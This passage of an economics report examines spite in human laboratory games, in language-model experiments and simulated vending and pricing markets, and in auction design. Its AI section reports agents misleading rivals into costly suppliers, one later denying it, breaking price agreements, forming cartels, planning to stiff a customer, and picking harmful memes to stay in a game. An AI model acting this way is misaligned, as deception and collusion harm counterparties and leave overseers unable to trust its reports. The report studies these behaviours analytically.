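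Some advantaged players may have burned money because they expected others to burn theirs. According to Jeon and Mago, participants burned less, and paid more attention to the price, in a later version by Zizzo where they could not lose money themselves.

### Expecting the worst of a partner

In the joy-of-destruction game, both players start with the same expected amount, which removes the initial inequality. In one version, each player has $10 and can pay $1 to destroy $5 of the other's money. They decide at the same time and play once.

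| | Partner doesn't burn | Partner burns |
|---|---|---|
| Player doesn't burn | 10 for each | 5 for the player, 9 for the partner |
| Player burns | 9 for the player, 5 for the partner | 4 for each |

Burning protects nobody in this game, because it can't stop the partner from burning too. It always costs 1 and destroys 5, so an agent willing to give up a fixed amount per unit of harm would make the same choice whatever it expected its partner to do. People's choices do depend on what they expect. In Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, 86% of those who burned openly expected their partner to burn as well. If the partner burns, a player who also burns ends up level at 4 each, while one who doesn't ends up behind, with 5 against 9. A dislike of falling behind is therefore enough to explain the choice. Burning is clear evidence of spite only when the player expects the partner not to burn.

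Fear has an even stronger effect when attacking first does protect the attacker. Jeon and Mago describe a game by Abbink and de Haan in which a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and ability to strike back. The destruction rate was 78% when both players had this option and zero when only one did. In a similar experiment by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the participants struck first when both players could, but only 4% did when the other player was harmless. Once participants could defend themselves, most of those who had attacked did that instead.

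Other one-sided experiments found more destruction. Kessler and colleagues report a rate of 15.5%. Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago found a rate of about 11% among Americans who could reduce a stranger's income for free and knew nothing about that person. So a minority of people harm others even when they have no fear of attack, but the size of that minority varies between experiments.

### Scarcity in Namibia

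Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, played the joy-of-destruction game with 120 herders in southern Namibia, using the payoffs in the table. The payoffs were in Namibian dollars, and a day's wage in the area was about 40. Half of the herders lived on poor rangeland and half on land that produced at least four times as much plant matter.

On the poor land, 40% burned their partner's money, compared with 23% on the better land. The difference is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and a one-sided test is reasonable if one expects scarcity to increase spite. A two-sided test would give p of about 0.08, so the evidence is moderate.

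Fear of being attacked doesn't seem to explain the difference. The published percentages imply that about 15 of the 60 herders on the poor land expected their partner to burn, compared with about 16 of the 60 on the better land. Among those who expected no harm, 22% burned on the poor land and 7% on the better land. The herders weren't paid for accurate predictions, so some burners may have claimed to expect an attack as an excuse. If so, these percentages would understate spite.

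Hostile people might have moved to the worse land, but Prediger and colleagues consider this unlikely. Soil type explains the difference in plant growth, and newcomers need permission to settle. All participants shared an ethnic group and religion. The difference in money burning remained after the researchers accounted for herd size, so poverty alone doesn't explain it. If participants burned money because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, this would raise the rate in both areas but wouldn't by itself create a gap. Still, the study compares only two areas, which may differ in ways nobody measured.

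Scarcity did not make the herders less cooperative. In a second game, those on the poor land contributed 47% of their money to a shared fund, and those on the better land 45%. Burners tended to contribute more than others, so they were not hostile in every situation. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when they can gain something together and turn to spite when only their relative standing is at stake.

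Jeon and Mago cite a study by Saleh with a similar result. In a refugee camp, Syrians from districts with fewer facilities were more likely to destroy other people's money, especially the money of people from other districts.

### Punishing people who did nothing wrong

In some group games, participants pay to punish members who contributed generously to a shared fund. Kimbrough and Reiss note that researchers have observed this in many cultures. It looks like spite, but punishers may expect to benefit. Karakostas and colleagues excluded games with a single round of punishment partly because they could not tell whether this was the case.

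This objection doesn't apply if the punisher will never deal with the target again. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first paid people to count emojis in five pictures, with a bonus of £1 for getting all of them right. Some workers could get answers from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The researchers then gave each of 491 other people in the UK 40 pence, which they could keep or spend on destroying workers' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of a bonus, so 20 pence could wipe out a whole one.

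| Worker's use of the language model | Average share of bonus destroyed |
|---|---|
| No access | 10% |
| Had access, used it for no tasks | 10% |
| Used it for one task | 14% |
| Used it for three tasks | 25% |
| Used it for all five tasks | 36% |

The workers could not retaliate, so fear does not explain the destruction. Envy of their income does not explain it either, because participants who destroyed nothing ended up with £2.65 and the workers with £2.00. The workers had not broken any rules, since the experimenters had offered them the answers. Niszczota and Grützner conclude that participants thought the bonus was undeserved. Participants who rated a worker as lazier destroyed more, although they may have chosen their ratings to justify what they had already done.

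Participants may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted, which is harder to rule out here. Each participant made 13 decisions about workers who differed only in their access to the model and use of it, which may have suggested that use ought to matter. The results were similar when Niszczota and Grützner looked only at each participant's first group of decisions, but that group could already contain all six levels of use. Only one of the 13 decisions counted for payment, and Karakostas and colleagues find that asking people to decide for many possible cases in advance increases destruction.

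An unfair rule may also lead people to harm those who benefit from it. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Grosch and Rau in which a discriminatory rule left some workers without pay regardless of their performance. These workers destroyed more of their paid colleagues' money than unpaid workers did under fairer rules, although the colleagues had not chosen the rule.

### Who is watching

People harm others more often when they can hide it. In the original joy-of-destruction experiment, by Abbink and Sadrieh, destruction was free. The destruction rate was 8.5% when victims could tell what had happened, and nearly 40% when random losses could hide it. In experiments by Bauer and colleagues with more than 10,000 people, destruction also rose, from about 4% to 13%, when a group made the decision and nobody could trace it to one member.

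Jeon and Mago also report a study by Vorlaufer in rural Namibia that bears on whether participants destroy to please the experimenter. The destruction rate was 30% when the experimenter could identify decision-makers but other participants could not, 16% when people had to tell the experimenter in person what they had chosen, and 19% when not even the experimenter could identify them. If participants had mainly wanted to please the experimenter, having to report their choice in person should not have lowered the rate. But neither shame nor a wish to please explains the lower rate under full anonymity well.

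People may also destroy money out of boredom, because such a game may give them nothing else to do. Müller and colleagues found that people destroyed less when they had something else to do, and almost nothing when the experimenters described the money as the group's common property.

### Realistic rates of sacrifice

The price of harm in each game sets the rate of sacrifice g above which spite alone leads a person to act.

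| Experiment | Harm requires g above | Could the other player do harm too? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimbrough and Reiss | 0 | No | 13 of 45 did maximum harm at least half the time |
| Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago | 0 | No | 11% did harm |
| Niszczota and Grützner, workers without access | 0.2 | No | 10% of the bonus destroyed on average |
| Abbink and Herrmann, hidden | 0.2 | Yes | 26% did harm |
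| Prediger and colleagues | 0.2 | Yes | 32% did harm |
| Zizzo and Oswald | 0.02 to 0.25 | Yes | 62.5% did harm |

The lower rows overstate spite because they include fear and, in Zizzo and Oswald's case, inequality. The emoji experiment gives a cleaner estimate. Each penny bought the same amount of harm, so a participant with a fixed g above 0.2 should have destroyed the whole bonus. Since the average loss for workers without access was 10%, at most one participant in ten did so. Of the Namibian herders who expected no harm from their partner, about one in seven burned money. So it seems reasonable to assume that about a tenth of people have a g above 0.2 towards someone who has done nothing to them, and that most have a g close to zero.

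A fixed g describes the other results less well. When a worker had used the language model for every task, the median participant destroyed 20% of the bonus, as if setting a fine. Zizzo and Oswald's participants burned about as much when destroying a pound cost them 10 pence as when it cost 2 pence, and clearly less only when it cost 25 pence. Either most burners had a g above 0.1, or they cared more about burning than about its price.

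The stakes were also small. A herder gave up about a fortieth of a day's wage, and nobody in the emoji experiment needed to spend more than 20 pence. Masclet and Rebière, whom Jeon and Mago cite, found that people destroyed slightly less when the money was real than when the choices were hypothetical. These results don't show whether a manager would sacrifice a million at the same rate.

Even a g of 0.2 could matter in business, depending on the market. If both firms in the market with free production had this g, the price would fall from 0.33 to 0.29. Four equal miners with this g would spend 90% of the reward instead of 75%. In the market with two sellers and two buyers, this g towards each buyer is enough to nearly stop trade.

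## What AI agents have been seen to do to their rivals

About one person in ten seems willing to pay to harm a stranger who has done nothing to them. Experiments on AI models don't yet give a comparable figure, because most place the model in a contest, where harming a rival helps it win, or in a simulated market, where harming a rival is profitable.

### Eight models and a point game

*neuralFOMO* comes closest to the money-burning games. Eight language models each picked one of four options that gave points to themselves and to a peer. They chose three times: first with no information about the competition, then after learning whether they were ahead or behind, and finally after seeing what the peer had supposedly chosen. The researchers collected 896 conversations, or 112 per model, for each of three payoff tables. This is the first:

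| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Lead over the peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 |

If the model moves from A to B, it loses 1 point and the peer loses 5, the same ratio as in the joy-of-destruction game. If it moves on to C or D, both lose the same number of additional points, so the model's lead doesn't grow. An agent whose rate of sacrifice g is below 0.2 should therefore choose A, one with g between 0.2 and 1 should choose B, and one with g above 1 should choose D.

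The researchers' main example of spite is one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It began with A, saw an aggressive move by its peer, and switched to C, giving up four points to lower the peer's score. But B would have given it the same lead over its peer as C, and three more points. No value of g makes C the single best option in this table, and neither does a wish to win. The model may have been retaliating, or it may have made a mistake. It is also unclear which Qwen model this was, because the researchers list Qwen-3-72B among the models in the game but name Qwen-3-30B in the results.

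The other models behaved more consistently:

| Model | What it did | What this fits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | Moved to options that cost both sides points | High g, or a wish to win |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 | Chose B throughout | Moderate g, or a dislike of being behind |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Reliably chose B, citing fairness | The same |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash | Changed options with the peer's behaviour | No single g |
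| Grok-3-mini | Put its own points first | Low g |

The researchers call Mistral cooperative and say that Claude and DeepSeek maximise their relative advantage, although all three mostly made the same choice. B also isn't obviously the fair option, because it leaves the same two-point gap as A and halves the combined score from 12 to 6.

Llama's behaviour is the best candidate for spite. In the second payoff table, options B, C and D give the model 4, 2 and −1 points and the peer 1, −2 and −6, so each step from B to D increases the model's lead. Llama moved to options that severely penalised the peer, even when they gave it fewer points. An agent prefers C or D to B only if its g is above 2/3, much higher than most people's seems to be. But a model trying only to finish ahead would also choose D, and the instructions gave Llama a reason to try, since they presented the game as a 100-point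 evaluation and later included whether it was leading.

### What the scores measure

The researchers summarise the choices in three scores. The "self-first" score rises when a model gives up its own points, which is the opposite of what the label suggests. The other two measure how well the model protects its lead and how far it holds down the peer's points. The results for a model that always picks B show that these two scores depend on the payoff table as well as on the model.

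| Payoff table | Lead score | Score for holding down the peer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The researchers find that, across all models, interest in relative advantage fell in the second table and recovered in the third, where efforts to hold down the peer were strongest. A model that never changed its choice would produce the same pattern. Claude and DeepSeek kept choosing B, yet the researchers interpret their lower lead score in the second table as a loss of interest in relative advantage.

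The researchers told each model what its peer had chosen instead of having a peer play, so the pairings differ mainly in the opponent's name. This is a reasonable way to control what the model sees, but the game then shows how models react to a described rival, not how two models treat each other over time.

One of the messages about the score nearly provides the conditions for a test of spite. The researchers count a model as "lagging significantly" when no available option could make up its deficit. Harming the peer can't win the game at that point, so a model that understands its position and still does harm at a loss to itself has some other motive. However, the main scores are averages over turns and trials, so they combine this case with others where harm could still help.

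The same researchers also gave models four questionnaires about envy, adapted from ones for people. When presented with the idea of a more intelligent GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash called it a "lesser model" whose weaknesses it would exploit. But the researchers describe Gemini as mechanically optimising its own payoff in the point game, and it was the most modest of the eight models when asked to compare itself with an imaginary sibling. Its hostile answer may continue the tone of the statement it had to rate, which began "It is hard to bear when".

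The researchers report a correlation of −0.68 between Llama's questionnaire answers about workplace threats and the human pattern. A negative correlation means that the two patterns tend to be opposite, yet the researchers call this result the strongest alignment with people.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates how much models value their own payoff, the payoffs of others, equality and the environment, using 15 standard preference tests and three games about shared resources. Preferences estimated from the standard tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games. Estimates from one game did help predict choices in another, so the models' behaviour was not random. A model's answers about envy, or its choices in a single simple task, may therefore be poor predictors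 of how it would treat competitors in a market.

### Paying to punish

Some experiments let a model pay to harm another player with no chance of a later benefit. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play one-round games, 100 times each. In two of the games, the model could pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate, either with the model or with someone else.

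| Model | Punished when it was the victim | Punished on behalf of another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| o1 | 4 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 74 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Every target had broken a norm, so these high rates don't show spite. GPT-4o punished far more often on behalf of others than for itself, which looks more like enforcing a rule than like revenge. In the OpenAI and Google pairs, the model that reasons at length before answering punished less. DeepSeek's reasoning model punished less when it was the victim but slightly more on behalf of others.

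The ultimatum game gives a rough upper limit on spite. A responder that rejects a share s of the sum gives up s and makes the proposer lose 1 − s. If g is the weight a responder puts on the proposer's loss relative to its own, a purely spiteful responder rejects any share below g/(1 + g). The smallest share each of these six models would accept ranged, on average, from 7% to 22%. If spite were the only reason to reject an offer, g would be about 0.07 for o1, 0.11 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1. A taste for fairness would produce the same rejections, so the true values could be zero.

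The models in these two studies are old by now. The evidence on newer ones comes mainly from simulated markets, where harm usually pays.

### Vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade and transfer money. The agents know their rivals are AI systems, but not which models they are, because they use human pseudonyms.

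Press reports have mixed up the results of the two tests. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an average final balance of $11,181.87 when it ran its business alone. The average covers five runs, the usual number on this benchmark according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena round of 24 July 2026, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports the $11,182 as the result of a year of competition, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) makes the same mistake. Competition alone would lower Opus 5's profit, so the gap between $11,182 and $7,000 does not measure what it gave up to hurt its rivals.

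**Sending rivals to expensive suppliers.** Inc. reports that in an earlier Arena test, Claude Opus 4.6 misled its competitors into using expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret. Futurism adds that the model denied this several simulated months later. Misleading competitors in this way raises their costs, which an agent interested only in profit has reason to do. An agent with lexicographic spite would do it too, since sending an email costs it almost no money. The test can't distinguish profit from spite as the motive because the machines compete for the same customers throughout. If a model kept giving bad advice to a competitor that had moved to another city, that would point to spite.

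**Selling to desperate rivals.** Opus 4.6 also sold KitKats and Snickers to struggling competitors at a large markup. This is exploitative but weak evidence against spite, because a seller that wanted its rivals to fail could have refused to sell.

Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and dictate its prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model's reasoning about "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The same sentence mentions an opportunity to profit. If profit was the real motive, the plan was strategic harm. But a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its action, so the quotation is only moderate evidence of its motive.

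GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two competitors not to sell drinks below $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Each bottle cost $1.50, so Sol's profit per bottle fell from 65 to 64 cents, and it would come out ahead if the lower price raised its sales by more than 1.6%. If the three sellers had shared the customers equally and all the customers then switched to Sol, its profit would nearly triple. Sol deceived its rivals, but a selfish seller could have done the same, and would also have cut the price by only one cent.

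**Fixing prices.** A working cartel raises rivals' profits too, so spite cannot explain it. Opus 4.6 proposed to its three competitors that they all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. If such an agreement adds the same amount to the profit of each of four sellers, any seller with g above 1/3 would prefer to have no agreement. An agent that proposes one and means to keep it therefore probably has a lower g. Sol's proposal is not evidence of a lower g, because Sol broke it at once.

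Fable 5 was the only model that started price-fixing in its five Arena runs against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. GPT-5.5 may have refused because price-fixing is illegal, but a spiteful agent would also refuse, so its motive is unclear. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than the models before it, so the tendency to collude hasn't steadily risen or fallen in newer models.

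Fable 5 often identified its environment as a simulation, and it considered not paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that treats its rivals as unreal can hardly be trying to make them suffer, and its behavior may not carry over to a real market. Andon Labs notes that Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, and speculates that what it refuses to do depends on how easily others could detect it.

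There is better evidence that models will accept harm to others as a way to succeed. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose internet memes that would attract attention. When the models had to reach a target to stay in the game, they chose harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often on average. These memes harmed the people they attacked, not competitors, and the models apparently chose them for their own benefit.

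### Prices that stay high

Studies of automated pricing involve many more repetitions than the vending tests. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, set up a market in which four firms sell similar but not identical products and choose their prices at the same time. A language model ran each firm, with instructions to maximise the firm's long-run profit. The models couldn't communicate and didn't know how demand worked, but they saw everyone's prices from the previous 20 rounds. Lee tried 11 combinations of four inexpensive models and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds.

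Selfish firms would charge 1.33 at the one-round equilibrium, and a cartel would charge 2.05. Lee's demand formula implies that equally spiteful firms would charge less than selfish ones, 1.25 if each had g = 1/3 and about 1.17 at g = 1. The models mostly charged more than selfish firms would. When all four firms used the same model, Claude earned 79% of the extra profit available to a cartel, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT earned none, but only because its prices drifted above the cartel level and drove customers away.

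A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged 2.05 would raise its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and lower each rival's from 0.20 to 0.08, so both selfishness and spite favour the cut in the short run. The models that didn't undercut may have held back because rivals could cut their prices in response. Lee cites earlier work by Fish and colleagues in which language models that priced above the competitive level wrote about concerns over price wars.

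The results in mixed markets also fit poorly with spite. Gemini usually set the highest price, while its competitors charged a few cents less. It earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, yet once the market had settled, it responded to only about one in five new undercuts. An agent that cared about its relative payoff would have responded more often. But Gemini may not have noticed how far its profit had fallen behind, since each firm saw only its own profit and had to infer the others'.

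These models do not always keep prices high. In Lee's experiment, two GPT firms were enough to keep any market from settling. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) find that how a company uses a model can matter as much as which model it uses. They studied markets where sellers offer identical products and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Models that set a new price every round and saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high when they played each other. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models only occasionally chose a range of prices and the probability of charging each one, using summaries of their own past profits.

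Prices gradually fall in the second arrangement because the model becomes less likely to choose a high price after that price fails to attract customers. A model that mostly sees its own profits also has little information about what its rival is losing. Low prices therefore don't show that pricing agents are spiteful, nor do high prices in one set-up show that they will cooperate in another.

When Bichler and colleagues let the two kinds of seller compete, one sometimes set a high price and the other learned to stay just below it. The first then briefly cut its price to win customers before raising it again. This cycle could keep both firms' prices above cost, although the cut might look like an attack if seen alone.

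These studies provide little evidence about how agents with other instructions would behave. Lee told the models to maximise their own profit and set their reasoning to the lowest level each provider allowed. An agent would have a reason to lower its rivals' profits if a company told it to become the market leader or chose between agents by rank.

### A test that would separate the motives

A cleaner test would remove every way to profit from harm. The model would play once against a peer that cannot respond and has done nothing to it. Both would start with the same number of points, and nobody would rank them. The model would then choose between four options:

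| Option | Own points | Peer's points | What repeated choices suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the peer alone | 10 | 10 | g below 0.2 |
| Harm | 9 | 5 | g above 0.2 |
| Waste | 9 | 10 | Errors |
| Help | 9 | 15 | Altruism |

The third option matters because language models sometimes choose badly for no reason. If a model harms the peer in 14 of 100 trials and wastes a point in 10, most of the harm could be error, but error is an unlikely explanation if it harms the peer in 60 trials and wastes a point in 2. Researchers would also have to shuffle and reword the options, so that a model's preference for a certain position or phrase doesn't look like a motive.

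Varying how many points a model must give up for each point it destroys would then give an estimate of g. A model that gives up 1 point to destroy 20, but not to destroy 5, has g between 0.05 and 0.2. A model that harms its peer only when it loses nothing by doing so fits lexicographic spite, but it may also be indifferent, so that version of the test also needs an option to help the peer at no loss.

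To measure strategic harm, the researchers would repeat the game but let the peer's loss earn the model 2 points in a later round. The model then gets 11 points if it harms the peer and 10 if it doesn't, so a selfish agent would choose harm. Any increase in harm over the first version is strategic, while harm in the first version that error cannot explain comes from spite or something close to it. Further versions could let the peer start ahead or mistreat the model first, to test whether envy or revenge leads the model to do harm that it doesn't do in the basic game.

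The instructions are harder to get right. If a model harms the peer after researchers tell it to maximise its own points, that is strong evidence of a preference that conflicts with its task. If it does no harm, it may only be obeying, and might behave differently with a vaguer goal. But with no stated goal, a model may guess that it is supposed to win. Researchers would therefore need to test models both with and without a stated goal. The statistical method of Abels and colleagues could then help, because it estimates how much a model values other agents' payoffs while allowing for poor planning and random choices.

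None of the experiments described here combines these conditions for current models, and none shows how common spite is among agents deployed to handle real money for an owner. No published study appears to have found such an agent giving up its owner's profit to hurt a competitor when the agent had nothing to gain later, but researchers haven't ruled it out. To detect it, they would need the agent's records as well as market prices, because they would have to know what a harmful action cost and what the agent could have expected to earn from it afterwards.

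## Market rules that leave less room for spite

In a second-price auction, a losing bidder can harm the winner by bidding higher, because the highest losing bid sets the price. A seller can prevent this with rules under which nothing a loser does changes what the winner gets or pays. A posted price meets this condition because the seller sets it before anyone bids. For a single item and bidders with lexicographic spite, who harm rivals only when this costs them nothing, Aradhye and colleagues prove that every rule that prevents such harm is a variation on a posted price.

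### Fixed offers in a fixed order

In a threshold mechanism, the seller ranks the bidders and sets a price for each before anyone bids. The first bidder can buy the item at the price set for that bidder. If it declines, the second can buy at its own price, and so on down the list. If everyone declines, the seller keeps the item.

According to the theorem, a sale is individually rational, incentive compatible and proof against lexicographic spite if and only if it is a threshold mechanism. Being proof against such spite means that when everyone bids honestly, even a bidder that knew all the other bids would have no way to hurt someone while keeping its own payoff the same and helping nobody.

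Half of the theorem is easy to see. In a threshold mechanism, a bidder cannot affect those ranked above it. It can hurt those ranked below it only by paying more for an item than the item is worth to it, which a lexicographic bidder never does.

The other half takes any sale with the three properties and shows that it must be a threshold mechanism:

1. Losers pay nothing, or an honest loser would end up worse off than by staying out. The winner's price cannot depend on its own bid, or it would choose the cheapest bid that still wins. The price can therefore depend only on the rivals' bids.
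2. It cannot depend on those either. Suppose a bidder wins at a price of 4 against one set of rival bids and at 6 against another. With a single rival, that rival loses in both cases, so it can raise the price by 2 at no cost to itself. With more rivals, the proof changes their bids one at a time, and other bidders may win along the way. A counting argument shows that at least one of them changes somebody else's payoff without changing its own. Each bidder must therefore have one fixed price.
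3. When several bidders offer more than their fixed prices, the winner cannot depend on how much more they offer. If it did, someone could take the item away from one rival and give it to another for free. The winner depends only on which bidders exceed their prices, and this gives the ranking. The bidder that wins when all of them exceed their prices comes first, the one that wins when the first drops out comes second, and so on.

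First-price auctions fail the test even without spite. Bidders bid less than the item is worth to them, so a loser that learned the winning bid would often wish it had bid more.

A sale is anonymous if it treats bidders the same whatever their names, and ranking the bidders violates this. A sale is efficient if no loser bids more than the winner, but a ranking lets a bidder at the top take the item from someone further down who values it more. A seller can therefore combine either property with the other three only by never selling anything.

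The first result is less serious in practice than it sounds, because a seller could draw the order at random, which would treat all bidders equally until the draw. The model doesn't include lotteries, but bidders would face a threshold mechanism whichever order was drawn. No similar fix would make the mechanism efficient, because the seller would have to know who values the item most before choosing the order.

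### What the protection costs

The seller gives up some revenue, and the bidders give up some of the gains from trade. With two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the seller's best prices can be found by working backwards. The second bidder accepts a price p with probability 1 − p, so the seller's expected revenue is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. If the first bidder declines, the seller can still expect this 0.25 from the second. When the first bidder's price is q, the expected revenue from both is therefore q(1 − q) + 0.25q, which reaches its maximum of 0.391 at q = 0.625.

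The best ordinary auction for selfish bidders is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5. It raises revenue of 0.417 and creates a total surplus, the winner's average value for the item, of 0.583. Total surplus is lower with the fixed offers, at 0.539, because the item goes to the bidder who values it less about 8% of the time and stays unsold 31% of the time, compared with 25% in the auction.

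For longer lists, Aradhye and colleagues give each earlier bidder's price as (1 + t²)/2, where t is the price of the next bidder in line.

| Number of bidders | Revenue, fixed offers | Revenue, best ordinary auction | Surplus, fixed offers | Surplus, best ordinary auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.391 | 0.417 | 0.539 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 0.601 | 0.672 | 0.738 | 0.820 |
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.909 |
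| 100 | 0.963 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.990 |

The loss grows from 6% of revenue with two bidders to 11% with five. It eventually vanishes as the number of bidders increases, because a seller with many bidders can ask everyone for a price close to 1 and almost certainly find a buyer. Spectrum auctions, where spite is a realistic worry, tend to have only a few bidders.

These figures assume that the seller knows how values are distributed. If the two bidders' values actually ranged from 0 to 0.5, both bidders would refuse offers at 0.625 and 0.5, but a second-price auction without a minimum price would still sell the item.

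A seller interested only in revenue should welcome some spite. With two bidders and a spite weight of 1/2, a second-price auction without a minimum price earns the seller 0.556, much more than the 0.391 earned with this protection. A government that cares more about who gets a licence could offer it to the first bidder at 0.5 and, if that bidder declines, give it to the second for free. Revenue would then be 0.25, and total surplus would be 0.625, compared with 0.667 in a second-price auction among selfish bidders.

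### Spite that accepts a loss

A threshold mechanism does not stop a bidder that is willing to lose money to harm a rival. In the two-bidder example, suppose the item is worth 0.6 to the first bidder. Buying at 0.625 costs it 0.025. But if it declines, the second bidder can buy at 0.5, for an expected profit of 0.125. The griefing factor is therefore 5, so the first bidder buys if its rate of sacrifice g is above 0.2, which means a spite weight α above 1/6.

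More generally, it buys whenever its value is above 0.625 − 0.125g. Any positive g therefore leads to some spiteful purchases, because a bidder whose value is just below its price can deny the next bidder a profit at almost no cost. To rule this out completely with fixed offers, the seller would have to ensure that no later bidder could profit. It could do so by making only one offer to one bidder, but revenue would fall to 0.25 and total surplus to 0.375.

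The remaining spite does little damage, and in this example it raises total surplus. If the first bidder has g = 1, it buys whenever its value is above 0.5. Its expected profit falls from 0.070 to 0.063 and the second bidder's falls from 0.078 to 0.063, but revenue rises from 0.391 to 0.438. Total surplus rises from 0.539 to 0.563 because the first price was so high that, without spite, the item often went unsold or to a bidder who valued it less.

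Strategic harm is also still possible, since an incumbent that expects higher profits without a rival will accept the first offer just to keep the item from that rival. The outcome depends on who gets the first offer. In the earlier example of a licence that an entrant needs and a monopolist doesn't, the monopolist outbids the entrant, which is willing to pay 0.111. If the seller offers the licence to the entrant first, at 0.10, the entrant buys it before the monopolist receives an offer. This requires the seller to know which bidder is the entrant and to be allowed to favour it.

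### Several items

Even when prices and the order of buyers are fixed, a buyer choosing among several items can harm a rival by how it picks between options it likes equally well. Suppose two items cost 3 and 4, and each of two buyers wants only one. The first buyer values them at 3 and 4, so it gains nothing from either. The second values them at 3 and 5, so it gains 1 from the item priced at 4 and nothing from the other. If the first buyer takes the item priced at 4, it deprives the second of that gain at no cost to itself.

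The problem disappears if the items are identical and each additional one is worth no more to a buyer than the last. Aradhye and colleagues prove that the seller can then let buyers choose in turn, each at a fixed price per item. A buyer that takes fewer items than it wants leaves more for the others, which cannot hurt them, and one that takes more loses money.

Their result applies to the two licences from the discussion of clock auctions, where a company could raise its rival's bill by bidding for both. A values one licence at 10 and both at 12, while B values one at 9 and both at 10. If A chooses first and each licence costs 5, each company buys one, and neither can affect what the other pays. A could still buy the second licence out of spite, but it would lose 3 to make B lose 4, so it would do this only if its g were above 0.75.

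The price has to be roughly right. At 1.5 per licence, A would buy both, and B would get nothing, although B values one licence at 9 and A values a second at only 2. The condition on values is also restrictive. If A valued one licence at 4 and both at 12, it would not get a first licence at 5 and would never be offered the pair, so it would have to exaggerate its value for one licence to get both.

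For items in general, nobody has yet characterised all the rules that are proof against lexicographic spite. Aradhye and colleagues show that, with only two bidders, what a bidder pays under such a rule can depend on the rival's bid only through what the rival buys. With two items, the price of either item alone can therefore take at most two values, one if the rival buys the other item and one if it buys nothing, and the price of the pair can take only one. Combinatorial clock auctions violate this condition because a bidder's price varies with the rival's bids for packages the rival doesn't win.

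### Auctions that profit from spite

A seller can charge for spite instead of suppressing it. Tang and Sandholm derive the auction that earns the most from spiteful bidders. It generalises the economist Roger Myerson's 1981 optimal auction, which gives the item to the bidder with the highest "virtual" value, an adjusted version of the value the bidder reports. In Tang and Sandholm's auction, bidders pay even if the seller keeps the item, and the seller sometimes pays losers when another bidder wins. Charging bidders when the seller keeps the item makes sense if they would rather pay than see a rival get it.

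Chen and Micali (2016) take this idea to an extreme in *Auction Revenue in the General Spiteful-Utility Model*. In their model, each bidder can have a different rate of sacrifice, between 0 and 1, towards each rival. A seller who knows just one bidder's rate towards one rival, or even a positive lower limit for it, can collect as much money as they like without selling anything.

In an example of the method with two bidders and a target of 100, the seller knows that the first bidder has a g of at least 0.1 towards the second. Each bidder chooses whether to take part. If only the second takes part, the seller pays it 1,020. If both take part, the first pays 101 and the second receives 0.50. If the second stays out, the first receives 1 if it takes part and nothing if it doesn't.

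Suppose the first bidder's g is 0.1. If it stays out while the second takes part, it counts its rival's gain as a loss of 102. If it takes part, it loses 101 and counts the payment to its rival as a further loss of 0.05, so it prefers to take part. The second bidder always prefers to take part. The seller keeps 100.50 and never has to make the large payment.

This proof about a model does not give sellers a practical way to raise money. The first bidder would have to believe that the seller was ready to give its rival 1,020 for nothing. It would also have to be as willing to sacrifice 101 as a few pence, and the laboratory evidence on spite concerns only small sums. The result is still a warning that the right to stay out does not protect a spiteful bidder, because the seller can threaten to reward that bidder's rival.

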